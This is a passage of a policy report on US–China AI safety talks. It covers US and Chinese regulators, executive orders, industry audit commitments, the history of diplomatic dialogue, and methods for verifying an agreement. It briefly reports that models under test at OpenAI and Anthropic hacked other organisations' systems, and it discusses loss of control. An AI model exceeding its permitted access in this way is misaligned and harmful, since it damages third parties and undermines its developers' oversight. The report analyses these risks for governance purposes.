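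The White House has sought more direct oversight of CAISI. In October it planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

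Some observers think this could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Both could happen. CAISI might gain influence in Washington by moving closer to the president, but Beijing would then have less reason to trust its findings. Verdier had the same worry about financial regulators that lack independence.

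### The June executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave security agencies the leading role in judging frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, does not mention CAISI. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. The NSA's director then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order lists several officials the director should consult on that decision, none of them from Commerce.

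The voluntary process works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is likely to be "covered".
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order does not say that a model must pass any test, and it states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. The "covered" label is a judgment about how capable a model is at hacking, so a model could receive it despite excellent safeguards, and a less capable model could avoid it despite poor ones.

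The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The day before, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the president to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

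Keeping part of this secret makes sense because a published benchmark could reveal what American agencies know about attacking computers. But a foreign government cannot compare the American threshold with its own if it cannot see the test or the rules for using it.

The gap between expertise and authority is probably narrower for hacking than for other dangers, because the NSA has its own experts and now decides which models are covered. Biological misuse and loss of control fall outside the benchmark. The Energy Department has the expertise on nuclear dangers. According to Asia Society, the department's nuclear security agency has assessed Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society considers these the only classified evaluations of frontier models that any part of the US government had run regularly.

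### Auditors that the companies choose

The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary safety commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the industry. The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

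| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

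The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This makes the Accord relevant to loss of control, a danger that the June order's benchmark leaves out. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories.

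Outside auditors could give Beijing a regular check on American developers, which CAISI currently does not provide. However, the companies will choose the auditors, who have no deadline to finish their work. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so two auditors could approve quite different safeguards.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the Accord was signed, objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies select. Hiring an auditor does not by itself meet that objection. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the PCAOB inspects those auditors and can discipline them. None of the Accord's dated commitments creates a similar board for AI.

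### China's powerful regulator and its separate experts

CAC has the authority that CAISI lacks. Registration with CAC is the main clearance a generative AI service needs before reaching the Chinese public. CAC also has political weight, because a Communist Party commission on cyberspace oversees it. CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, runs that commission's general office and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

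Those ties help explain why CAC's tests concentrate on the content models produce. The ties also make CAC a difficult partner on biological weapons, which are far from its main work. CAC draws on technical bodies such as the national computer emergency response centre, but Asia Society finds no Chinese agency designed specifically to evaluate frontier AI risk.

Several other parts of the Chinese state have a share in AI policy:

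- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans investment and computing infrastructure.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and has represented China at international AI safety meetings.
- The Ministry of Public Security polices network security and cybercrime, while the Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence risks.
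- The armed forces follow commercial AI through their own channels.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international talks.

The foreign ministry will therefore probably be the visible negotiator, but it cannot direct CAC, the security ministries or the army. It also has no staff who can judge a model's dangers, so it relies on outside experts, especially at Tsinghua University.

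Many of those experts belong to CnAISDA, which China unveiled around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several members do. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most relevant work, but it also builds models. Two other members would be awkward partners for Washington. The FCC already rejects measurements from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and in 2025 the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations the government considers a security concern.

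China also has the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in February 2025 under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its head, Zeng Yi, has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. None of these institutes can make a developer submit a model or keep one off the market. Asia Society sees no sign that China's testers work as closely with developers as CAISI's do, or that they have CAISI's links to security agencies for testing models under classified conditions.

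This account is written from outside a secretive system, so it may miss evaluators within Chinese security agencies. Even if they exist, the United States could hardly rely on a body whose work it has never seen.

### What would each side be accepting?

| Body | Can it test for frontier dangers? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes, but needs developers' consent for unreleased models | No |
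| NSA | Yes, for hacking | No, but it decides which models are "covered" |
| US Commerce Department | Through CAISI | It has used export controls to restrict access |
| CAC | No published frontier tests | Yes, for public services in mainland China |
| CnAISDA | No, though some members can | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | No |

The US federal government does not approve frontier AI models, so it has no approval for China to accept. An American developer might have a report from CAISI, if it had agreed to a test, and a secret finding from the NSA about its model's hacking abilities. By early 2027 it might also have an opinion from an auditor it had hired. But the developer could lawfully skip the government tests and release the model anyway, so in practice China would be recognising the developer's own judgment.

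The US government can still intervene forcefully. Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer. But an approval reached by bargaining among the president's advisers gives a foreign regulator no standard to compare with its own, even if Chinese officials may see the process as a de facto licensing system.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public, so Washington would have a real decision to recognise. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could not learn from that decision whether the model would help someone grow a virus. If Washington turned to Shanghai AI Laboratory instead, it would get a relevant answer, but the laboratory could not make the developer act on it.

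Authority matters less if the two countries exchange only test results. Chinese laboratories tested phones for the FCC without having or needing any power over the American market. A Shanghai laboratory could likewise run a biology test on an AI model competently and leave the decision to others.

Even then, someone with authority has to make sure the testing laboratory receives the right model, punish false reports, and require a new test after the developer changes the system. CAISI cannot promise Beijing any of this for American models, or even that OpenAI or Anthropic will submit their next models.

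### Could talks create the missing regulators?

Asia Society hopes that talks between the two governments will push China to concentrate its testing in a few CnAISDA members and give those members real powers, and that the talks will also speed up institution-building in Washington. On this view, the lack of suitable regulators is a reason to start talks.

There is some precedent. Talks with the EU in the 1990s led NIST to create its programme for overseeing American testing laboratories. But that programme supported regulators whose powers nobody disputed, such as the FCC. The same talks could not make OSHA or the FDA rely on European assessors against their own judgment.

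Talks could probably get each government to name a technical contact, which would be useful because American officials have had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers. Foreign negotiators would find it much harder to move power from one agency to another. CAC has little reason to surrender control over AI services to a group of research institutes. In Washington, authority has been moving toward the White House and the NSA. The NSA also carries out cyber attacks and espionage, so Beijing would be reluctant to show it a Chinese model. Asia Society does not see the NSA as an obvious participant in the first talks.

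Whether the United States has a credible regulator does not depend on China. A bill before the House of Representatives in July 2026, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and authorise $20 million for it. A broader draft would have CAISI license the organisations that audit frontier models, though developers could still ignore the auditors' recommendations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that little may happen until an accident or a sudden advance frightens people, after which Congress might strengthen CAISI quickly. Congress created the PCAOB in much the same way, after Enron collapsed.

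## Which assumption do the two governments and their advisers work from?

The United States and China have promised each other only what each might want to do anyway, and neither has let the other check whether it is keeping its word. American officials have called more demanding steps, such as pausing AI development, unrealistic while the two countries compete. Outside advisers disagree about whether to accept this view. Sceptics in each country also suspect that the other side's interest in safety is really about chips or technological dominance.

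### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They published separate accounts and agreed on little beyond an interest in talking again. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on AI chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

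The choice of delegates did not help. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led China's side, with CAC in a supporting role. In a Brookings Institution essay, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say that the United States had sent technical experts to meet political officials, and that the conversation drifted toward politics and trade.

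In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally said so.

The second Trump administration showed little interest in a safety dialogue until the spring of 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, and four days later the Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were possible but hard to propose to a competitor.

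The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

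Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Trump said on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The next day the US government announced two modest steps in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two governments would hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American and Chinese texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gives the date as "in November". The two governments also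 agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still pending, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a separate round took place in November, neither government appears to have publicised it. They may have counted the leaders' next meeting, which Bessent had said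 would advance the dialogue, as the November round.

Trump and Xi held that meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments have since described it in three different ways:

- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
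- Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he speaks at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations.
- China's official account, in Xinhua's Chinese-language report, has Xi calling for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions.

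The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

| Commitment | What the other side can check |
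|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Very little without access to nuclear command systems |
| A government dialogue on AI (May and September 2026) | Whether officials turn up, and how well they answer questions |
| An incident channel (September 2026) | Whether anyone answers, but not which incidents the other side keeps quiet about |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026, by the American account) | Almost nothing, because an attack looks much the same whether a person or a program ordered it |
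| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026, by Trump's account) | Nothing until someone defines them |

### What the governments seem to assume

Both governments treat misuse by terrorists and criminals as a harmony game, in which each does best by being careful whatever the other does. Neither wants an extremist group to learn how to grow a virus. If American officials explained how they test for that danger and China ignored the advice, the United States would lose little.

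On limits to AI development, however, Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes him, allows for two readings. The hopeful one is that the United States would reconsider if China cooperated. A pause would then be an assurance game, in which the obstacle is a lack of evidence about the other side. The gloomy one is that the United States would keep racing even if China cooperated, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

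Trump's remarks support the pessimistic reading. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppressed the technology. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

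China's assumption is harder to identify. Xi said in July, September and November that AI must always remain under human control, without saying what China would do or accept to ensure it. Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a more specific post, which many observers took as a signal of Beijing's conditions. CCTV asked the United States to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition and to prove that any rules would bind American companies. It also suggested investigating Anthropic, making it disclose more and submitting it to outside audits.

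One post is weak evidence of government policy, but its demand for audits suggests that some people in Beijing want evidence from American developers that they don't have to take on trust, just as Washington would want from the Shanghai laboratory.

China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials discussing AI safety were therefore also negotiating tariffs. This makes it easy to exchange a safety promise for a trade concession, which several American advisers think would be a mistake.

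### Should each country act on its own?

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the two countries can make progress without trading promises. He calls trust between them "both unrealistic and unnecessary" and doubts that they could agree now on binding rules with real force. But each has its own security reasons to prevent an AI disaster, so the most important decisions will be domestic ones.

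Talks would help each country do this better. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while Chinese officials have four years' experience regulating AI services. Sheehan admits that explaining how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to explaining how to build it. He would probably still share a technique with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable.

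He also expects talks to reveal how well the other side understands the risks. If Chinese officials said they took biological misuse seriously, the Americans could not simply believe them, but detailed discussion would often show whether the officials had thought hard about the problem. In the Shanghai case, such discussion would help CAISI judge whether the testers were competent, but not whether they had reported their results honestly.

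Sheehan's approach depends mainly on the two countries being in a harmony game. But he also fears that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume the worst, which could make the race more dangerous. That fear fits an assurance game, because it arises only if one country's caution depends partly on the other's.

Sheehan's case would weaken if governments or developers started dropping precautions because their rivals had not adopted them. The evidence so far is mixed. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were slowing their work, without waiting for China to do the same. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned at the time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a national security risk. A company may be willing to give up a few weeks of its lead for safety, but not all of it. Sheehan accepts that parallel action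 may not be enough.

MacCarthy and Schonander support the same approach and set narrower limits for the talks. They want government specialists to meet often and compare how they test for a short list of dangers, including cyber attacks, weapons and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would adopt a safeguard in exchange for the other adopting one. The talks would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing model weights.

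Their example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi had to negotiate when and how to announce it, but the situation was a pure harmony game because each government already wanted to keep humans in control of the weapons.

The Brookings argument against using the arms control model for this dialogue is that red lines or limits on releases could come only after the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust. The history of arms control doesn't entirely support that order. The United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles while each still suspected the other, because inspections could provide some of the confidence they lacked. The argument is stronger when based on access, since neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of admitting the other's inspectors to its AI laboratories.

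Open-weight models are the hardest case for MacCarthy and Schonander. They concede that nobody knows how to keep such a model safe once people can download and alter it, and they hope that joint research will help. The weak safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 show how much work remains. If the research fails, the main remaining precaution will be to withhold the weights of the most dangerous models. China might not do that alone, and the Brookings approach would prevent American negotiators from pressing for it.

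### Should they agree on limits?

Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities", as MacCarthy and Schonander quote him. He also wants the United States to tighten chip controls and keep as large a lead as it can, but would leave those controls out of the safety talks. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has made a less ambitious proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft.

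McGuire's proposal makes sense if each country would not limit itself alone but might do so if the other did too. That fits either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma with penalties for cheating. It is unclear from his quoted remarks which he has in mind, though his wish for a large lead suggests he would not rely on Chinese goodwill.

A large US lead would make an agreement safer for Washington because, if China cheated, the United States could resume development and probably stay ahead. But it would make the agreement less attractive to Beijing, because equal limits could leave China permanently behind.

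Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the prospects for talks as a fellow at the research group GovAI, thinks China has taken this view of nuclear weapons. It appears to be racing to reach parity instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position. He expects China to be similarly wary of a deal on AI and reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires.

McGuire's approach would have little chance of working if China kept refusing limits even when they came with fair checks and equal restrictions on American companies. His case would also weaken if both countries adopted similar limits without an agreement, since they would have less reason to bargain.

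The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to discuss slowing AI development because humans might lose control of the technology. It cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 that models they were testing had hacked other organisations' systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to pace development.

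The think tank argues that this requires self-interest on both sides rather than trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The Party probably believes it can manage Chinese developers and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under investor pressure. Beijing should therefore want to know how Washington plans to prevent that.

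This is a plausible account of why China might talk, but a slowdown is closer to an assurance game than a harmony game, because China cannot protect itself from a runaway American system by being careful at home. Self-interest gives both countries a reason to seek a slowdown, but they would still need trust or checks to maintain it.

The think tank proposed five results for the September talks:

1. A channel for urgent safety concerns
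2. A definition of a genuine security threat from frontier AI
3. A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
4. A commitment to publish research on aligning and controlling AI
5. A joint presidential statement on loss of control

The two governments agreed to the first and set a rough date for more talks, though those talks are not specifically about pacing. Their published terms contain none of the rest.

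Publishing control research is the easiest of the remaining proposals, because the United States could benefit even if China published nothing. Chinese developers might use the American methods, which would make their models less likely to escape control. The other proposals depend more on what the Chinese government does. The best test of the think tank's view would be a Chinese offer to slow down under checks that American officials considered adequate. If the United States still refused, Bessent's remark about China would look like an excuse, and the assumption of an assurance game would be wrong about the United States.

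### Can they cooperate while distrust lasts?

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, criticizes both governments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao writes that Washington asks to discuss shared dangers while treating China's AI industry as a threat. Beijing asks for serious technical talks but has not published a clear agenda, so Americans have largely set the terms.

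Xiao would have the two countries begin with the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. They could also name categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations. A joint technical group would compare methods for testing models before release, and agencies would name emergency contacts. Xiao suggests child protection and the effects of AI on jobs as less sensitive subjects where the governments could show goodwill.

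These proposals assume different kinds of cooperation. Stopping terrorists is a harmony game. Emergency contacts address an assurance problem. Neither government wants a conflict, but one attacked by a malfunctioning AI agent might think its rival had ordered the attack and retaliate. A ban on certain cyber operations is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since each side might want to keep the option of using them in a war.

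A similar promise has already failed. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on the hackers' intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge.

Xiao thinks meaningful progress probably requires some mutual confidence, and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. In November, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, but Xi and Trump still met and discussed AI. This suggests talks can survive such restrictions, although what they agreed was vague, which is consistent with Xiao's warning.

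Political crises are a more serious threat to this approach. China suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues after then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Practical cooperation would be much less useful if China cut off contact in this way during an AI emergency, and even one unanswered alert would seriously weaken Xiao's case.

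### Is safety a cover for something else?

Some Americans suspect that Beijing wants talks mainly to hold off American pressure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes this view of the May summit in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). It argues that Xi spoke of strategic stability to gain time, and that China wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation expects future meetings to test commitments and limit risks without resolving the underlying competition.

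Kimmel reports a similar argument about AI, that long negotiations can delay changes China dislikes and let it appear responsible without giving up much. He adds that American officials may also have reasons to talk without acting, such as wanting an achievement to announce after a difficult summit.

These sceptics assume something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which China would accept any American concession and keep as little of its own promise as it could. The link between AI and trade talks gives this assumption some support. Sheehan, who shares part of their concern, says that a country would not do serious safety work as a half-hearted concession, and that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips.

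On the other hand, China kept talking after the November restrictions, although it had apparently won no relief from them. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they may buy under licence, as China tries to build its own supply. That would be surprising if Beijing's main aim were access to American chips, though it may be holding out for better ones. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be China adopting a safety measure that put it at a disadvantage, such as withholding a competitive model's weights for many months, without any American concession in return.

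Chinese critics suspect the opposite, that Americans use safety to keep China behind. A recent article in Chinese state media accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to Kimmel. When Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies over claims that they had copied American models, China's commerce ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

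They too assume a prisoner's dilemma, but with the United States as the country that would exploit an agreement. They can cite American behaviour as evidence. Anthropic gave organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their own software. The programme grew to 150 organisations across 15 countries, but included no Chinese organisations, and Anthropic turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Bessent praised the understanding on military decisions, but said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

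Limits on American companies would be evidence against the charge that Washington is trying to contain China. The Center for American Progress points out that Washington has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, while Chinese open-weight models remain exempt from the voluntary framework for testing American models. A Chinese critic could answer that the June order against Anthropic was an export control aimed at foreigners. Published rules and independent audits would be more persuasive, because Beijing could check whether the rules applied to American models sold in the United States.

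Some Chinese advisers are less suspicious. A centre at Fudan University (2026) judged after the May summit that the long-term prospects for AI cooperation "remain promising".

### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel asked two groups which topics could still be workable despite these suspicions. Seven respondents were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six worked on AI safety in unofficial dialogues. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5, first for the chance of meaningful progress and then for how much that progress would reduce serious risks.

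Both groups generally thought cooperation was valuable. But the former officials gave a better than even chance to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The people from unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about almost everything. When Kimmel combined the ratings for feasibility and value, weapons misuse, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors and nuclear risk ranked highest.

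On most of these subjects the two governments are in a harmony game. The poll was very small, and Kimmel recruited participants through his contacts and their referrals. It also cannot show why the former officials were more pessimistic. They may understand Beijing better, or they may have spent so long in failed talks on other subjects that they underestimate the effect that fear of AI could have.

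## What would have to be checked in a US–China AI agreement, and how?

Inspectors could not check the "minimum guardrails" that Trump described after the Shenzhen summit, because nobody has defined them. A verifiable agreement needs claims specific enough to be true or false. In a paper published five days after the summit, Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals into such claims and how to check them.

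The wording of a claim largely determines how intrusive the check has to be. Negotiators might consider these four:

| Claim | Where the evidence is | Access needed | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| This released model refuses to help make pathogens | In the model's answers | An ordinary account or a downloaded copy | Whether a request that nobody tried would succeed |
| This model was tested before internal use | In the developer's records and machines | Records, staff, and proof of which model ran when | Whether anyone used it off the record |
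| No training run exceeded this amount of computing | In every large group of AI chips in the country | Chip counts, logs, and inspectors or devices in data centres | Whether there are hidden chips |
| The weights are secured against theft | In the developer's defences | Detailed knowledge of those defences | Whether a thief knows of a flaw that the inspectors missed |

### What each claim demands

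American testers could check the claim about refusals remotely, using the model, good questions and a virologist to judge the answers. A single dangerous answer would disprove the claim, but confirming it is harder. If the model refused all 3,000 requests in a random sample, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that it would answer fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. But an attacker doesn't choose requests at random, and can keep trying until one works. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing, argues that such tests cannot verify the safety claims that governments now demand.

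People can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so Washington might prefer a claim about what the model can do without them. Checking such a claim for a closed model would require the developer's cooperation.

The claim about internal use matters because a model can do harm before its release, as the hacking that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July showed. Outsiders cannot see what a company does with an unreleased model, but a cryptographic hash could help them. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and it doesn't reveal the file's contents. The Shanghai developer could give American officials the hash of its model on the day of the test, and inspectors could later compare it with the hash of the model running on the company's machines.

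A match would show that the company was using the model it had tested, but it would not rule out that someone had used the model the week before. To rule that out, inspectors would need a complete record of what the company's computers had run, or an employee willing to tell them.

The claim about training computation covers a whole country, so no single developer's records can prove it. The claim about theft is hard to check because each government might be the thief the other is worried about. An American inspector who learned exactly how a Chinese laboratory protects its model weights would also learn how to attack it.

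Negotiators could replace "secured" with a narrower requirement, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Copying it would take a little over two hours at 125 megabytes a second, but nearly 12 days at one megabyte a second. Inspectors could test that limit without learning about the rest of the defences. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so each side would still depend partly on the other's security staff.

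### Overseers, proofs and infrastructure

Shih and colleagues describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches whose mechanisms vary in maturity. The methods that other researchers have worked out in detail fit roughly into the same three categories.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | What the inspected side reveals | Maturity in late 2026 |
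|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Documents, site visits, interviews and reports from staff | A judgment by inspectors or auditors | Possibly a great deal, since people notice things they did not come to see | Usable now, if the host agrees |
| Proof | A private model or data set, and a program both sides have approved | Evidence that the program produced the stated result | Little beyond the result | Established for small calculations, not for whole frontier training runs |
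| Infrastructure | Signals from chips, cables and power supplies | A record of what the machines did, to compare with what the owner declared | Chip numbers and power use, and in some versions code and data traffic | Prototypes |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, divides verification into six layers. They chose layers that fail for different reasons, so one can catch what another misses. Three depend on people and belong under oversight: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three are features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

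On-site inspection needs the least preparation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This requires no new technology, but neither government has offered to allow such inspections.

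Whistleblowers are most useful when a violation involves many people. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 64 per cent if 50 people know, but about 10 per cent if only five do. The real chances could be much lower, because a government can choose loyal staff and punish those who talk. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of the personnel layers unclear for this reason, although whistleblower programmes and interviews are the most ready for use of the six layers.

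### Checking a calculation without seeing the data

Proof-based methods address the objection that inspectors learn too much. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data. The other party sees only the result but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. The Shanghai developer could in principle prove that the model with a particular hash had scored 30 per cent on an agreed biology test, without ever giving American officials the model.

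This approach has drawn interest in China. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University (Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*) wants developers to keep records that show any tampering, and outside testers to run tests that others can repeat. She notes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

A cryptographic proof covers only the calculation it was produced for. It can establish a model's score on a biology test, but not that the test was a good one or that the developer has no other model. Producing a full proof also normally takes much more computing than the original calculation, which is a serious obstacle when that calculation used a whole data centre for months.

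Recomputation is a cheaper substitute. The developer keeps a log of its work, including the code, the data and saved copies of the model at different stages. The checker reruns randomly chosen pieces of the log and compares the results with those recorded. If 1 per cent of the pieces were false and rerunning a false piece always exposed it, checking 300 pieces would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

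In practice, reruns would be less reliable, because AI chips can produce slightly different answers to the same calculation and checkers have to allow for those differences. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun is an unsolved problem.

The rerun also needs computers that both sides trust. American officials would not trust machines that only China controlled, and a Chinese developer would not send its training code to a data centre in the United States. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report led from Oxford, proposes a data centre that both countries have inspected and that can run such checks without exposing either side's secrets. It would be combined with special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres where developers do their ordinary work.

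### Monitoring the machines

The most informative hardware would be the AI chips. Some chips already have a sealed area where only approved code can run and even the machine's owner cannot read the data. If a model were both tested and later used in such an area, the area could confirm that it was the same model each time. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

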